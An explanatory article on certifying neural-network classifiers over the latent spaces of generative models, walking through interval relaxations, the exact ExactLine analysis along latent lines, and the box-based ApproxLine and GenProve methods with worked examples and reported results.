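# Robustness certification over the latent spaces of generative models

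## What is a robustness certificate over a latent space?

Robustness certification means proving that a neural network's output stays the same when its input changes in a specified way. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take an image as a list of pixel values and return a score for each class, such as dog or zebra. The class with the highest score is the classifier's prediction. Classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs can still change their prediction after an alteration too small for a person to notice. Testing can find such failures but cannot rule them out, because even a narrow range of alterations can produce far more images than anyone could run through the network.

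A certificate over a latent space covers images made by a second network, the generator. The generator turns a vector, called the latent code, into an image, and the latent space is the set of all such codes. Changing the code can turn a head, thicken fog or change a hairstyle in the image. The user chooses a set of codes, called the latent set, and a program tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer on every image the generator makes from that set.

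### Proofs about pixels

The older kind of certificate starts from a single image c and a norm ball around it, meaning all images within a fixed distance of c. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses a handwritten 7 of 28 × 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 contains every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixel in c by at most 0.1. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the straight-line distance from c, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. The property to prove is that every image in the ball gets the label y. Equivalently, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, must stay above zero across the whole ball.

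A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to determine whether the condition always holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field's annual contest scores verifiers. A correct proof or a correct counterexample, meaning an input from the set that breaks the condition, earns 10 points. An answer of "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong result loses 150 points.

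The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs is interval arithmetic, which replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, a neuron might multiply its input by 3 and then apply a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. If the input lies between 2 and 3, the product and the output both lie between 6 and 9, which in this case is the exact range.

If a neuron adds two inputs, x and −x, before its ReLU, its output is always 0. But for x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic adds the ranges [0, 1] and [−1, 0] without tracking that one input is the negative of the other. The result is [−1, 1], which the ReLU cuts to [0, 1].

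That last range is a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains every value the neuron can take. The relaxation is enough to prove the property "the output is below 2", and the proof is valid because no real output lies outside the range. A verifier that never proves a false property is sound. The property "the output is below 0.5" is also true, but the method fails to prove it because the range also contains 1. The value 1 is a spurious counterexample, meaning that the relaxation allows it but the neuron never produces it.

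The same thing happens at the end of a classifier. If one class's score lies in [0.1, 0.2] and another's lies in [0.3, 0.4], the classifier always picks the second class. If the ranges are [0.1, 0.2] and [0.15, 0.4], they overlap, but Albarghouthi stresses that the check is one-sided, so the overlap doesn't show that the classifier ever fails.

A complete verifier decides whether each property it is given holds. Such verifiers exist because most networks contain no loops and each ReLU is either on or off, so a program can in principle work through the combinations. But there are many combinations, and *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes the complexity of complete certification as exponential in the network's width. Many tools therefore give up completeness but stay sound, and look for tighter relaxations, such as linear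 bounds that keep some of the relations between neurons.

The soundness of many verifiers assumes exact real arithmetic, but networks run in rounded floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues note that an input extremely close to a decision boundary may switch class depending on the numerical details of the run.

### Changes that have no formula

Norm balls describe noise well, and formulas can describe some visible changes. Brightening an image adds the same number to every pixel. Rotating it by an angle δ moves the pixel at (i, j) to (i cos δ − j sin δ, i sin δ + j cos δ). The rotated images form a curved and awkward set, but the single parameter δ describes it.

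No one has a formula of this sort for a dog getting to its feet, a new hairstyle or rain. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the same street sign under varying amounts of snow. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) makes the same point about real-world changes in general, and adds that people can often collect examples of a change even when they cannot write a formula for it.

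Widening the pixel ball does not solve the problem. A turned head changes many pixels by large amounts, and a ball wide enough to include it also includes many other images. At an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the ball around the handwritten 7 includes the all-black and all-white images. No classifier should call those a 7, so the property is false for any sensible classifier and cannot be proved.

### The generators

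This field uses four types of generator. They differ in whether they include an encoder, a network that maps an image to a latent code, and in whether generating from that code gives back the same image.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator alongside a second network that scores images as real or generated. Training pushes the generator towards images that score as real. GANs make sharp pictures, but they have no encoder. Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) point out in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* that finding the code of an existing photograph is therefore a separate problem, and that some researchers train another network to solve it.

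A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs the generator, here called a decoder, with an encoder. For each image, the encoder returns a centre and a spread, which together describe a distribution of plausible codes. The decoder turns a code from that distribution into an approximation of the original image. The difference between the two images is the reconstruction error.

The networks in a conditional VAE receive an extra input, which in Wong and Kolter's version is the original image. During training, the encoder receives an original and a changed version of it, and the decoder learns to rebuild the changed version from the original and a code. A third network, the prior, receives only the original and gives the region of latent space where codes for its variations should lie. Inversion is again approximate.

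Every step of a normalizing flow is invertible, so the flow can run in either direction and recover an image exactly from its code. However, according to *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021), flows apply only where the number of latent dimensions in the code equals the intrinsic dimension of the data, roughly the number of independent ways the data vary.

### The property and the shape of the latent set

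Write G for the generator, f for the classifier, Z for the latent set and y for the correct label. The central property is:

for every z in Z, the highest score in f(G(z)) belongs to class y.

The output of G is the input of f, so together they form one network, the composed network, which maps latent codes to class scores. The image is one of its inner layers. The approach is practical because the verifier starts from Z, which can be as simple as a line or a box, even though the images that G produces from Z may form a very irregular set in pixel space. The verifier can treat the composed network much like any other, but that network is deeper than the classifier alone because it includes the generator's layers.

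The property rests on two assumptions. The first is that y is the correct label for the image generated from every code in Z. If the code moves so far that a 3 turns into an 8, a classifier that still predicts 3 is wrong, however stable its output. The second is that generated images represent real ones well, since the guarantee can be no better than the generator, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges.

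Latent sets come in three main shapes. A segment specification is the straight line between two codes, {z₁ + α(z₂ − z₁) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image. The codes in between give the head at intermediate angles. The property to certify is that a detector for an attribute such as baldness returns the same result all along the line. Yuan and colleagues start at the code of a single photograph and move a fixed distance along a direction that stands for one change, such as closing the eyes.

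An axis specification lets chosen latent dimensions vary, each within its own interval. One benchmark in the 2026 competition connects a conditional GAN, which generates the view from an aircraft, to a controller that keeps the aircraft on the taxiway. The inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent variables that range from −0.8 to 0.8 and account for changes in the surroundings. The construction is the same, although the property concerns the controller's numerical output rather than a class.

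A region specification is a ball around one latent code. Wu and colleagues use it with a conditional VAE to cover fog, blur and brightness. For an image x, their set of variations is {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}, where μ(x) and σ(x) are the centre and spread that the prior network computes for x. Because σ(x) rescales the ball, the same radius δ can correspond to different amounts of fog for different images. Training such a conditional VAE requires pairs of original and changed images. The method in *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) does not need such pairs because it uses directions of variation already present in pre-trained GANs.

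### How strong the guarantee is

For a line of latent codes along which a generated head turns, a deterministic guarantee means that the classifier gives the same answer for every code on the line. If the answer changes on even a short stretch, the guarantee is false.

Probabilistic bounds are useful when the property fails on part of the latent set. They are guaranteed lower and upper limits on the share of the set that has the property, for example that the answer is right on at least 95% of a line of latent codes. Mirman and colleagues compute these limits by tracking how much of the line ends up in each part of the output space. The word "probabilistic" refers to the share, which depends on how one weights the codes (evenly, in their example), and not to any uncertainty in the limits.

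A statistical guarantee is based on random samples, so it holds only with a stated confidence below 100%. The simplest method draws codes at random and counts the failures. It can easily miss short failing stretches. If one ten-thousandth of the line fails, 10,000 random points will all miss the failing part more than a third of the time.

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with an average of its answers over many noisy copies of the latent code, and a theorem gives a distance within which the averaged answer cannot change. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses Gaussian noise and certifies a latent ball, while *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) stretches the ball into an ellipsoid along chosen facial attributes. In practice the average is estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only at a given confidence level. It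 also applies only to the averaged classifier and doesn't guarantee anything about the original one.

Some papers use "probabilistic certification" for guaranteed bounds on a proportion, and others use it for claims that hold with high probability. Yuan and colleagues renamed the first kind "quantitative" to distinguish the two.

### An early proposal

Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proposed generative models as a way out of a different difficulty. Researchers were checking robustness around the images of a test set, which is finite, whereas what people want is robustness on any image the classifier might meet. Fijalkow and Gupta let a generator stand in for "any image". With one generator G_c for each class c, they call a classifier (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class,

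P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for all z′ with ‖z − z′‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is a random code from a normal distribution. In words: pick a code at random, and with probability at least 1 − δ the classifier is right on everything within ε of it. Checking this means proving the property on many small latent balls and estimating from the sample how often the proof succeeds. By their reckoning, 10,000 codes fix the proportion to about one percentage point.

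The experiments used GANs that draw single digits. Five people first looked at 100 generated images. They identified 96 correctly, and all five rated 63 as near-perfect. Eight classifiers, each with over 99% accuracy on the usual 10,000 test images, were then tested on digits from a GAN trained on rotated, sheared and shifted examples. Their accuracy ranged from 92.82% to 97.66%, and the classifiers trained on such distortions scored highest. The generated images therefore revealed differences between the classifiers that the test set did not. It is harder to tell how much of the drop in accuracy is due to the classifiers, because people could not identify every generated digit either.

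Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two GANs on separate halves of a larger digit collection and got nearly the same scores from both. This is some evidence that the result does not depend on one particular generator, though two GANs with the same design and the same kind of data could well share the same flaws.

They did not carry out the proofs because one robustness check on a medium-sized network took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes, and a decent estimate needed tens of thousands of checks. Instead, they searched for counterexamples, which are pairs of nearby codes whose images the classifier labels differently. They tried two search methods, one that took random steps and one that followed the gradient of the composed network, and both found such pairs in under a minute. The following year, Mirman and colleagues reported the first proofs for visible changes of this kind, using a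 latent set restricted to a line.

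## How can a network be analysed exactly along a line between two latent codes?

Along a line between two latent codes, a network built from ReLUs switches from one linear function to another at only finitely many points. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) presented ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all of these points, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Checking a property at each of these points shows whether it holds on the whole line.

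The method relies on affine functions, which multiply their input by fixed weights and add a constant. An affine function maps a straight line to a straight line and keeps proportions, so the point a third of the way along the input line maps to the point a third of the way along the output line. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine, and a ReLU is affine while its input keeps the same sign. A network made of such layers is piecewise linear, which means its input space divides into regions and the network is a single affine function on each. ExactLine cuts the line wherever it passes from one region into the next.

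### Cutting the line at a ReLU layer

Let Q and R be the two ends of a straight segment as it enters a ReLU layer, with one component, Q_i and R_i, for each neuron i. At a fraction α of the way from Q to R, the neuron's input is Q_i + α(R_i − Q_i). This reaches zero at

α_i = −Q_i / (R_i − Q_i).

If α_i lies between 0 and 1, the neuron switches on or off at that point, and the algorithm cuts the segment there. Otherwise the neuron keeps its state along the whole segment. Each neuron adds at most one cut to a segment, because its input changes at a constant rate along the segment and can cross zero only once.

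Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with an invented network for loan applications. It takes an applicant's age x₀ and income x₁, in thousands of dollars, and returns an approval score and a premium on top of the basic price:

score = ReLU(−1.7x₀ + x₁ + 3)

premium = ReLU(2x₀ − 1.3x₁ + 3)

A 20-year-old applicant who earns $30,000 expects their income to rise steadily to $50,000 by age 30. The inputs to the two ReLUs therefore run from (−1, 4) to (2, −2). The formula gives 1/3 for the first neuron and 2/3 for the second, so the cuts fall at about age 23.3 (income $36,667) and age 26.7 (income $43,333). After the ReLUs, the output follows straight segments joining (0, 4), (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 0). Those four points determine the score and the premium throughout the ten years.

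### Adding more layers

Suppose the algorithm has already cut the line at P₁, P₂, …, P_n for the first part of the network, g. Between neighbouring cuts g is affine, so it maps the piece between P_i and P_{i+1} to the straight segment between g(P_i) and g(P_{i+1}). The algorithm applies the ReLU formula to this segment. If it finds a crossing a fraction t of the way along, it adds a cut at P_i + t(P_{i+1} − P_i) on the original line. It does this for every piece, then moves on to the next layer. For a composed network, it works through the generator's layers first and then the classifier's.

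One published NeurIPS review of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) called this the most straightforward method, applied repeatedly, and doubted that it was new. The doubt had some basis. Earlier that year, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) had counted the pieces along lines in much the same way, one layer at a time, though to study how complicated trained networks are rather than to prove properties of them.

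The loan numbers can also serve as a tiny generator. Let the two outputs be the brightnesses a and b of a two-pixel image, on an arbitrary scale. A classifier computes one hidden neuron from this image, h = ReLU(b − a − 1). Its score for the correct class is h + 2a, and its score for the only other class is always 1/2, so the margin is h + 2a − 1/2.

The input to the hidden neuron is 3, 1, −2 and −3 at the generator's four points. It changes sign a third of the way along the middle piece, which adds a fifth point at α = 1/3 + (1/3)(1/3) = 4/9.

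| Position α | Pixel a | Pixel b | Hidden neuron h | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 5/2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7/2 |

### Reading off the certificate

All five margins are positive, and this proves that the classifier is right on the whole line. On a piece with ends P and P′, the output at a fraction t is

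f((1 − t)P + tP′) = (1 − t) f(P) + t f(P′),

a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends. The gap between two class scores is a weighted average in the same way. If the correct class is ahead of another class at both ends, it is ahead everywhere in between. With more than two classes, the same check has to succeed against each of the others.

The cut from the classifier, at α = 4/9, also matters. If the other class's score were 3/4 instead of 1/2, every margin would fall by 1/4. The generator's four points would still pass, but the margin at 4/9 would be −1/12. Interpolating on either side shows that the classifier would be wrong between α = 5/12 and α = 11/24, which is 1/24 of the line. Eleven evenly spaced test images, at α = 0, 0.1, …, 1, would all miss that stretch. The exact method finds it and gives the share of the line on which the classifier is right, 23/24, instead of lower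 and upper bounds.

A failure at an endpoint is a real failure of the network, because the endpoint is an actual latent code that the generator turns into an image. The method uses no relaxation, so in exact arithmetic it is sound and complete for a line.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) point out in *SyReNN* that the endpoint check works for any set of linear inequalities that must all hold. It does not work directly for conditions with an "or". Suppose the property accepts either "dog" or "wolf", and the scores for dog, wolf and fox are (10, 0, 6) at one end of a piece and (0, 10, 6) at the other. Both ends pass, but halfway along the scores are (5, 5, 6), so the leading class is "fox". Cutting the piece again wherever the leading class changes fixes this.

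Sotoudeh and Thakur first applied ExactLine to a network that advises a pilot how to avoid another aircraft. Along a line of head-on approaches that differed only in distance, ExactLine found a stretch where the network advised "strong left" inside a longer stretch of "weak left". The sampled points they plotted for comparison missed the "strong left" stretch.

### Smooth functions and rounding

Some networks contain functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, that no finite number of affine pieces can reproduce. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. It is a natural last step for a generator because pixel brightness has the same range. ExactLine cannot treat either function exactly. Sotoudeh and Thakur left them to future work and suggested enclosing such curves between linear bounds. The decoders that Mirman and colleagues analysed avoid the problem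 by ending in an affine layer.

If the classifier ends in a sigmoid, the verifier can leave it out and compare the scores from before the sigmoid, since a sigmoid never changes which of two scores is larger. But a sigmoid between the generator and the classifier has to stay, because it alters the image the classifier receives.

Floating-point rounding affects ExactLine even on purely piecewise-linear networks. In Sotoudeh and Thakur's experience, the errors shift the cuts slightly and are unlikely to matter in practice. For users who need more rigour, their 2021 paper offers the option of running the whole analysis with exact fractions or confirming the result afterwards at higher precision.

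Analysis with exact fractions proves the property for the ideal network, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which comes out as 0 in double precision if the computer works from left to right and rounds down. In a different order the answer would be 1, and the order can vary with the hardware and software. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images that exploit such errors, and concludes that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against maliciously chosen inputs or weights.

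How much rounding error matters depends on the margin. Rounding will not overturn the smallest margin in the table, 1/6, in a network with three neurons. But a certificate for a deep network whose smallest margin is a hundred-millionth would need a bound on the rounding error before anyone relied on it.

### How many pieces there can be

A ReLU layer with d neurons cuts a segment in at most d places. The next layer can cut each piece in up to d places, so after l layers the number of pieces is at most on the order of d^l. Three layers of 1,000 neurons could in principle produce about a billion pieces.

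That is still far fewer than for a full-dimensional set of inputs. Sotoudeh and Thakur compare their bound with an earlier exact method that tries every on-off combination of the neurons in a layer. A layer of d neurons has 2^d combinations, so the upper bound for a network of l layers is (2^d)^l. With 1,000 neurons, 2^d has more than 300 digits.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of pieces is at most on the order of d^(lk) for an input space with k dimensions. The exponent is therefore l for a line and 32l for a latent space with 32 dimensions. They also prove that, even for networks with a single input, deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard when the number of layers can grow, so no efficient algorithm for all such networks is likely to exist.

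Trained networks usually have far fewer linear pieces along a line than the worst case allows. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random initial weights, the average number of pieces is proportional to the number of neurons times the length of the line. They then trained small networks on handwritten digits and found that the count stayed close to the number of neurons throughout training. *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions* (2023) reports a similar result for networks with three hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The count can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as in a known construction that produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. But adding a little noise to its weights removes most of the teeth, and ordinary training is unlikely to find weights that have to be so precise.

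The number of pieces is also manageable for larger classifiers. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested three convolutional networks for small colour photographs along lines from an all-black image to a test image, and found averages of about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. ExactLine often finished within seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, without a graphics card. In the 2021 paper, 100 lines took 20.8 seconds on the smallest of the three networks and 615.5 seconds on the largest, or about 0.2 and 6 seconds per line.

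Much larger networks were slower to analyse. One run on classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of full-sized photographs, took over an hour. Most of that time was spent on very large max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small window and add a cut to the line wherever a different value becomes the highest.

Sotoudeh and Thakur's 2021 tool extends the method to flat, two-dimensional sets, which it cuts into polygons. For the aircraft network, each slice had between 31,000 and 39,000 polygons and took 10 to 13 seconds to analyse. A standard relaxation method, run separately on each cell of a 100 × 100 grid, took more than two minutes per slice and still left the boundaries between different pieces of advice imprecise. Beyond two dimensions, tracking all the faces and edges of the pieces took too much computation. The method therefore cannot be used when ten latent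 dimensions vary at once, and checking many separate lines through the same region would leave the codes between them unchecked.

### Why generators are harder than classifiers

Unlike a classifier, which can ignore most of what changes in an image, a generator has to produce those changes. Consider the line between the codes of a face and its mirror image. If the generator were affine along this line, the middle image would be the pixel-by-pixel average of the two faces, a blurred double exposure. To show the head turning instead, the generator has to follow a bent path through pixel space, and each bend starts a new affine piece. Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators produce more pieces, and suggest calling the number of pieces "generative resolution".

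Analysing the classifier also takes more computation. Its input is a long chain of short segments, rather than the single straight line of an ordinary pixel-space analysis, and it can split each segment further. Hanin and Rolnick's result holds for curves too, with the number of pieces again proportional to length. A path that winds through pixel space is longer than the straight line between its ends, so it should cross more of the classifier's boundaries.

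The algorithm runs out of memory before it runs out of time, because it has to store the values of an entire layer for every endpoint. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so 100,000 endpoints would need about 5 gigabytes for the image layer alone. Mirman and colleagues ran their own version of the exact method on a graphics card with 12 gigabytes. Their decoder generated faces of that size and had 74,128 neurons, and the attribute detector that followed it had another 24,676. On lines between 100 pairs of celebrity photographs, the exact analysis frequently ran out of memory, and each time it could show only that the share of correct answers was between 0 and 1, which is always true.

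With networks adapted to handwritten digits, the exact method completed all 100 pairs but took more than twice as long as ApproxLine. Mirman and colleagues designed ApproxLine to save memory by approximating parts of the line.

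## How do boxes make the analysis of a latent line affordable?

Like ExactLine, ApproxLine follows a latent line through the network, but it replaces runs of short segments with boxes. A box gives a lower and an upper limit for every neuron in a layer. Storing a box takes two vectors, however many segments it replaced, and later layers never split it. However, a box also contains values that the network never produces. Mirman and colleagues presented ApproxLine in 2020, and its successor, GenProve, followed in 2021.

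### Why one convex set is not enough

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Boxes are convex, and so are the other shapes that most verifiers use, such as zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed directions to a centre, with each direction scaled by a number between −1 and 1.

Suppose a verifier encloses all the images on a latent line in one convex set. Because the set contains the images at both ends, it also contains their pixel-by-pixel average. If the ends are a face and its mirror image, the average is a double exposure that the generator never produces, yet the proof succeeds only if the classifier classifies it correctly too.

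Even the most precise convex relaxation has this problem, because the convex hull, the smallest convex set around the images, contains the average. The problem remains if the relaxation tracks which code produced which image, because a convex set of pairs (α, image) that contains (0, first image) and (1, last image) also contains (1/2, average image). Mirman and colleagues conclude that PROVEN, a 2018 method that derives probabilities from linear bounds on a network's outputs, would return a lower bound of 0 on such lines.

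A proof that uses convex sets can still succeed if the classifier is right on every image in the hull. But the hull around a turning head contains many images that do not look like photographs, and the classifier's training does not prepare it for them.

The solution is to use many small sets. The two ends of a very short stretch of the line produce nearly identical images, and their average is nearly identical to both. A union of small convex sets can therefore follow a bent path closely, although the union is not convex.

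### Segments and boxes

ApproxLine keeps a list of segments and boxes that together contain every value a layer can take. The list starts with only the latent line. Segments go through each layer exactly as in ExactLine.

Interval arithmetic propagates a box through a layer. If a box has centre c and half-widths r, an affine layer with weights M and constants b turns it into a box with centre Mc + b and half-widths |M|r, where |M| contains the absolute values of the entries of M. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound of the box with 0.

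Before some layers, the program also relaxes the list. It can replace a segment with its bounding box, the smallest box that contains it, and merge several boxes into one that contains them all. These operations can enlarge the set but never shrink it, so it still contains every true value. If every segment and box in the final list satisfies the property, the property holds on the whole latent line.

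How often the program relaxes determines how much computation it needs. The useful settings lie between never relaxing, which gives the exact analysis, and boxing the latent line before the first layer, which gives plain interval arithmetic. Interval arithmetic is fast but usually too imprecise to prove anything.

### A worked example

Mirman and colleagues illustrate the method with two-pixel images whose pixel values can be negative. As the code moves along the latent line, the image moves in straight segments from (1, 2) to (−1, 3), (−1, 3.5), (1, 4.5) and finally (3.5, 2). Halfway along the latent line, the image is (0, 4). The average of the two end images is (2.25, 2), which is not on the path.

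Each segment's weight is the share of the latent line that it comes from, regardless of its length in pixel space. The weights here are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The second segment is less than a quarter as long as the first in pixel space, but it has the same weight because it comes from an equally long stretch of the latent line.

The classifier begins with a ReLU. The first pixel changes sign halfway along the first segment and halfway along the third, so the ReLU cuts both in half and divides their weights equally. Six segments remain:

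| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (0, 2.5) | 0.1 |
| (0, 2.5) | (0, 3) | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) | (0, 3.5) | 0.2 |
| (0, 3.5) | (0, 4) | 0.1 |
| (0, 4) | (1, 4.5) | 0.1 |
| (1, 4.5) | (3.5, 2) | 0.4 |

The first five segments are short and close together. ApproxLine replaces them with a single box, in which the first pixel ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 2 to 4.5. The box's weight is the sum of the five segments' weights, 0.6. The program now stores four points, two for the box and two for the remaining segment, instead of the seven that the exact analysis would store.

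The last layer computes scores for two classes, and we want to know how often class 1 scores higher. It does so everywhere in the box, which contributes 0.6. The remaining segment contains a point where class 1 scores 2.75 and class 2 scores 3. A simple count that accepts only sets where class 1 scores higher everywhere therefore gives a lower bound of 0.6.

The program can be more precise about the segment, because it has the exact position of the segment's points. It can cut the segment where the two scores are equal and count only the part where class 1 wins. That part includes the end at (1, 4.5), which also belongs to the box, where class 1 always wins. The true share is therefore somewhat above 0.6, and this cut would give it exactly.

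The box does not make the result less precise here because it lies entirely on one side of the decision boundary. The two-pixel images made from the loan network show what happens when a box crosses the boundary. On the middle third of that line, the image moves from (0, 2) to (1, 0), so one pixel brightens as the other darkens. A box around this segment does not record that link, so it also contains (0, 0), where the margin is −1/2. The analysis then could not certify the middle third. It would show only that the classifier is right on at least 2/3 of the line, although it is right on all of it.

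### Choosing what to relax

Before each convolutional layer, ApproxLine relaxes only the chains of connected segments that have more than 1,000 endpoints. It moves along each chain and boxes consecutive segments until it reaches a segment that is too long, has passed a set number of endpoints, or reaches the end of the chain. It then merges these boxes into one, leaves the next segment exact, and starts boxing again after it.

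Two settings control this process. The relaxation percentage p determines which segments are short enough to box. A run stops at any segment longer than the p-th percentile of segment lengths in the chain. The clustering parameter k limits each run to about t/k endpoints, where t is the number of endpoints in the chain.

For example, if a chain has 10,000 endpoints, p = 0.02 and k = 100, only the shortest 2% of segments can go into boxes, and no box replaces a run of more than about 100 endpoints. A higher p saves memory but reduces precision. A higher k does the opposite because it makes the boxes smaller. Setting p to 0 turns relaxation off.

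Many verifiers start with a coarse approximation and refine it if the proof fails. Mirman and colleagues did the reverse because their program ran out of memory far more often than time. The program starts with precise settings that usually work. Each time it runs out of memory, it makes the approximation coarser by multiplying p by 1.5 and k by 0.95, then starts again.

### From weights to guaranteed bounds

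Let D be the set of outputs with the desired property, and let e be the total weight of the parts of segments that lie in D. The probabilistic bounds are:

lower bound = e + the weight of all boxes that lie entirely inside D

upper bound = e + the weight of all boxes that overlap D

The program computes what share of the latent line ends up in each box, but not where in the box the outputs lie. For every box that crosses the edge of D, the lower bound counts all the outputs as outside D, and the upper bound counts them all as inside. The gap between the bounds is the total share of the line in those boxes. Rounding aside, the true share in D always lies between the bounds, since no step involves random sampling.

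The analysis has to carry the weights through the whole network because shares computed separately for each network cannot simply be combined. Suppose a generator produces sharp images from 90% of the codes, and a classifier is right on 90% of all sharp images. Most of the generator's sharp images might still be among the 10% that the classifier gets wrong.

Carrying a distribution through a network often takes a lot of computation. In their survey of verification methods, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write that existing tools for this scale less well than tools that carry only sets. ApproxLine avoids most of the extra computation by working with a line on which every code is equally likely. An affine layer keeps the codes evenly spread along each segment, so one number per segment describes the distribution.

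Singh and colleagues also describe a way to get a lower bound without tracking any distribution. A user can divide the latent set into parts, run an ordinary verifier on each, and add up the sizes of the parts where the proof succeeds.

### Results on faces and digits

Mirman and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as baldness. They trained two kinds of encoder and decoder, an ordinary VAE and CycleAE, which trains the decoder as in a GAN and also pushes the codes towards a normal distribution.

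The main comparison used a CycleAE with 32 latent dimensions and a detector for the 40 attributes. For 100 random pairs of photographs with identical labels, the program analysed the line between the codes of the two photographs. For each attribute, it bounded the share of the line on which the detector gives the same result as at the first endpoint. Mirman and colleagues call this share attribute consistency and averaged it over all attributes and pairs.

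With p = 0.02 and k = 100, ApproxLine's average bounds were less than 0.002 apart, and the analysis took under 30 seconds. A method based on hybrid zonotopes was faster but proved nothing. The exact analysis took about as long as ApproxLine, but it often ran out of memory, which made its average bounds much wider.

Sampling also took about as long and gave much wider bounds on average. The sampler drew random codes until a 99.99% confidence interval was narrower than 0.002, but it often reached the 60-second limit first. By the usual approximation, reaching that width takes about 3.8 million samples if the true share is one half, and about 700,000 if it is 95%.

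The comparison put sampling at some disadvantage. Mirman and colleagues chose the target to match ApproxLine's best result, and they recorded bounds of 0 and 1 for every timeout, although a sampler that stops early still gives a usable interval. An interval five times as wide needs only a twenty-fifth of the samples. Sampling is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who needs the share to within a percentage point and accepts a small risk of error, but it cannot replace ApproxLine when certainty is required.

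Two more precise zonotope methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, needed too much memory to run on the face networks. Mirman and colleagues ran them on networks for handwritten digits, where they finished quickly but again proved nothing on any of the 100 pairs. The paper says the digit decoder has 74,128 neurons in the main text but 14,512 in the appendix, and the layers listed in the appendix add up to the smaller number. If the smaller number is correct, the zonotopes failed even on a decoder a fifth the size of the face decoder, which strengthens the case against convex relaxations.

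### A turning head and an added moustache

The next experiment compared four generators, VAEs and CycleAEs with 32 or 64 latent dimensions, on one photograph of a face and its mirror image. Each was trained for 20 passes through the data. Since none of the 40 attributes depends on the direction a person faces, the detector should detect the same attributes at every point on the line.

For the worst of the four generators, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay correct on the entire line. CycleAE with 64 dimensions did best. For each attribute without a proof, the detector's answer was wrong somewhere on the line, so the relaxation was not to blame. The probabilistic bounds were less than 0.000003 apart and took under 50 seconds each to compute. These results come from a single photograph, so the ranking of the generators could well be different for another face.

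In the other experiment, the line starts at the code of one photograph and ends at that code plus twice a latent vector that stands for a moustache. ApproxLine proved that the detector's answers for 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay correct on the whole line. Its answer for "NoBeard" is correct on at least 83.522% and at most 83.528% of the line.

These bounds leave almost no doubt about the share, but someone would have to look at the images to find the cause of the failure. The detector may confuse moustaches with beards. Alternatively, the latent vector may add stubble to the chin as well as a moustache, in which case the detector is right to change its answer and the original label no longer fits the image.

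### GenProve and deterministic proofs

*Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) introduces the method's successor, GenProve. Like ApproxLine, GenProve tracks non-convex sets and provides both deterministic guarantees and probabilistic bounds. It is meant for a wider range of changes, including age and hair colour, and for networks of realistic size.

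Deterministic proofs remained difficult. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, cite the 2021 paper's result that GenProve proved 23.8% of the deterministic queries for ConvMed, a classifier with 64,000 activations. The remaining 76.2% may not all be failures of the method. Sometimes the answer does change along the line, as in the turning-head example, and no sound verifier could then prove that it stays the same.

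Hanspal and Lomuscio write that the method uses boxes and probabilistic statements because deterministic verification of this kind did not scale beyond small networks. Their alternative replaces the decoder with an invertible encoder during verification, which avoids much of the computation.

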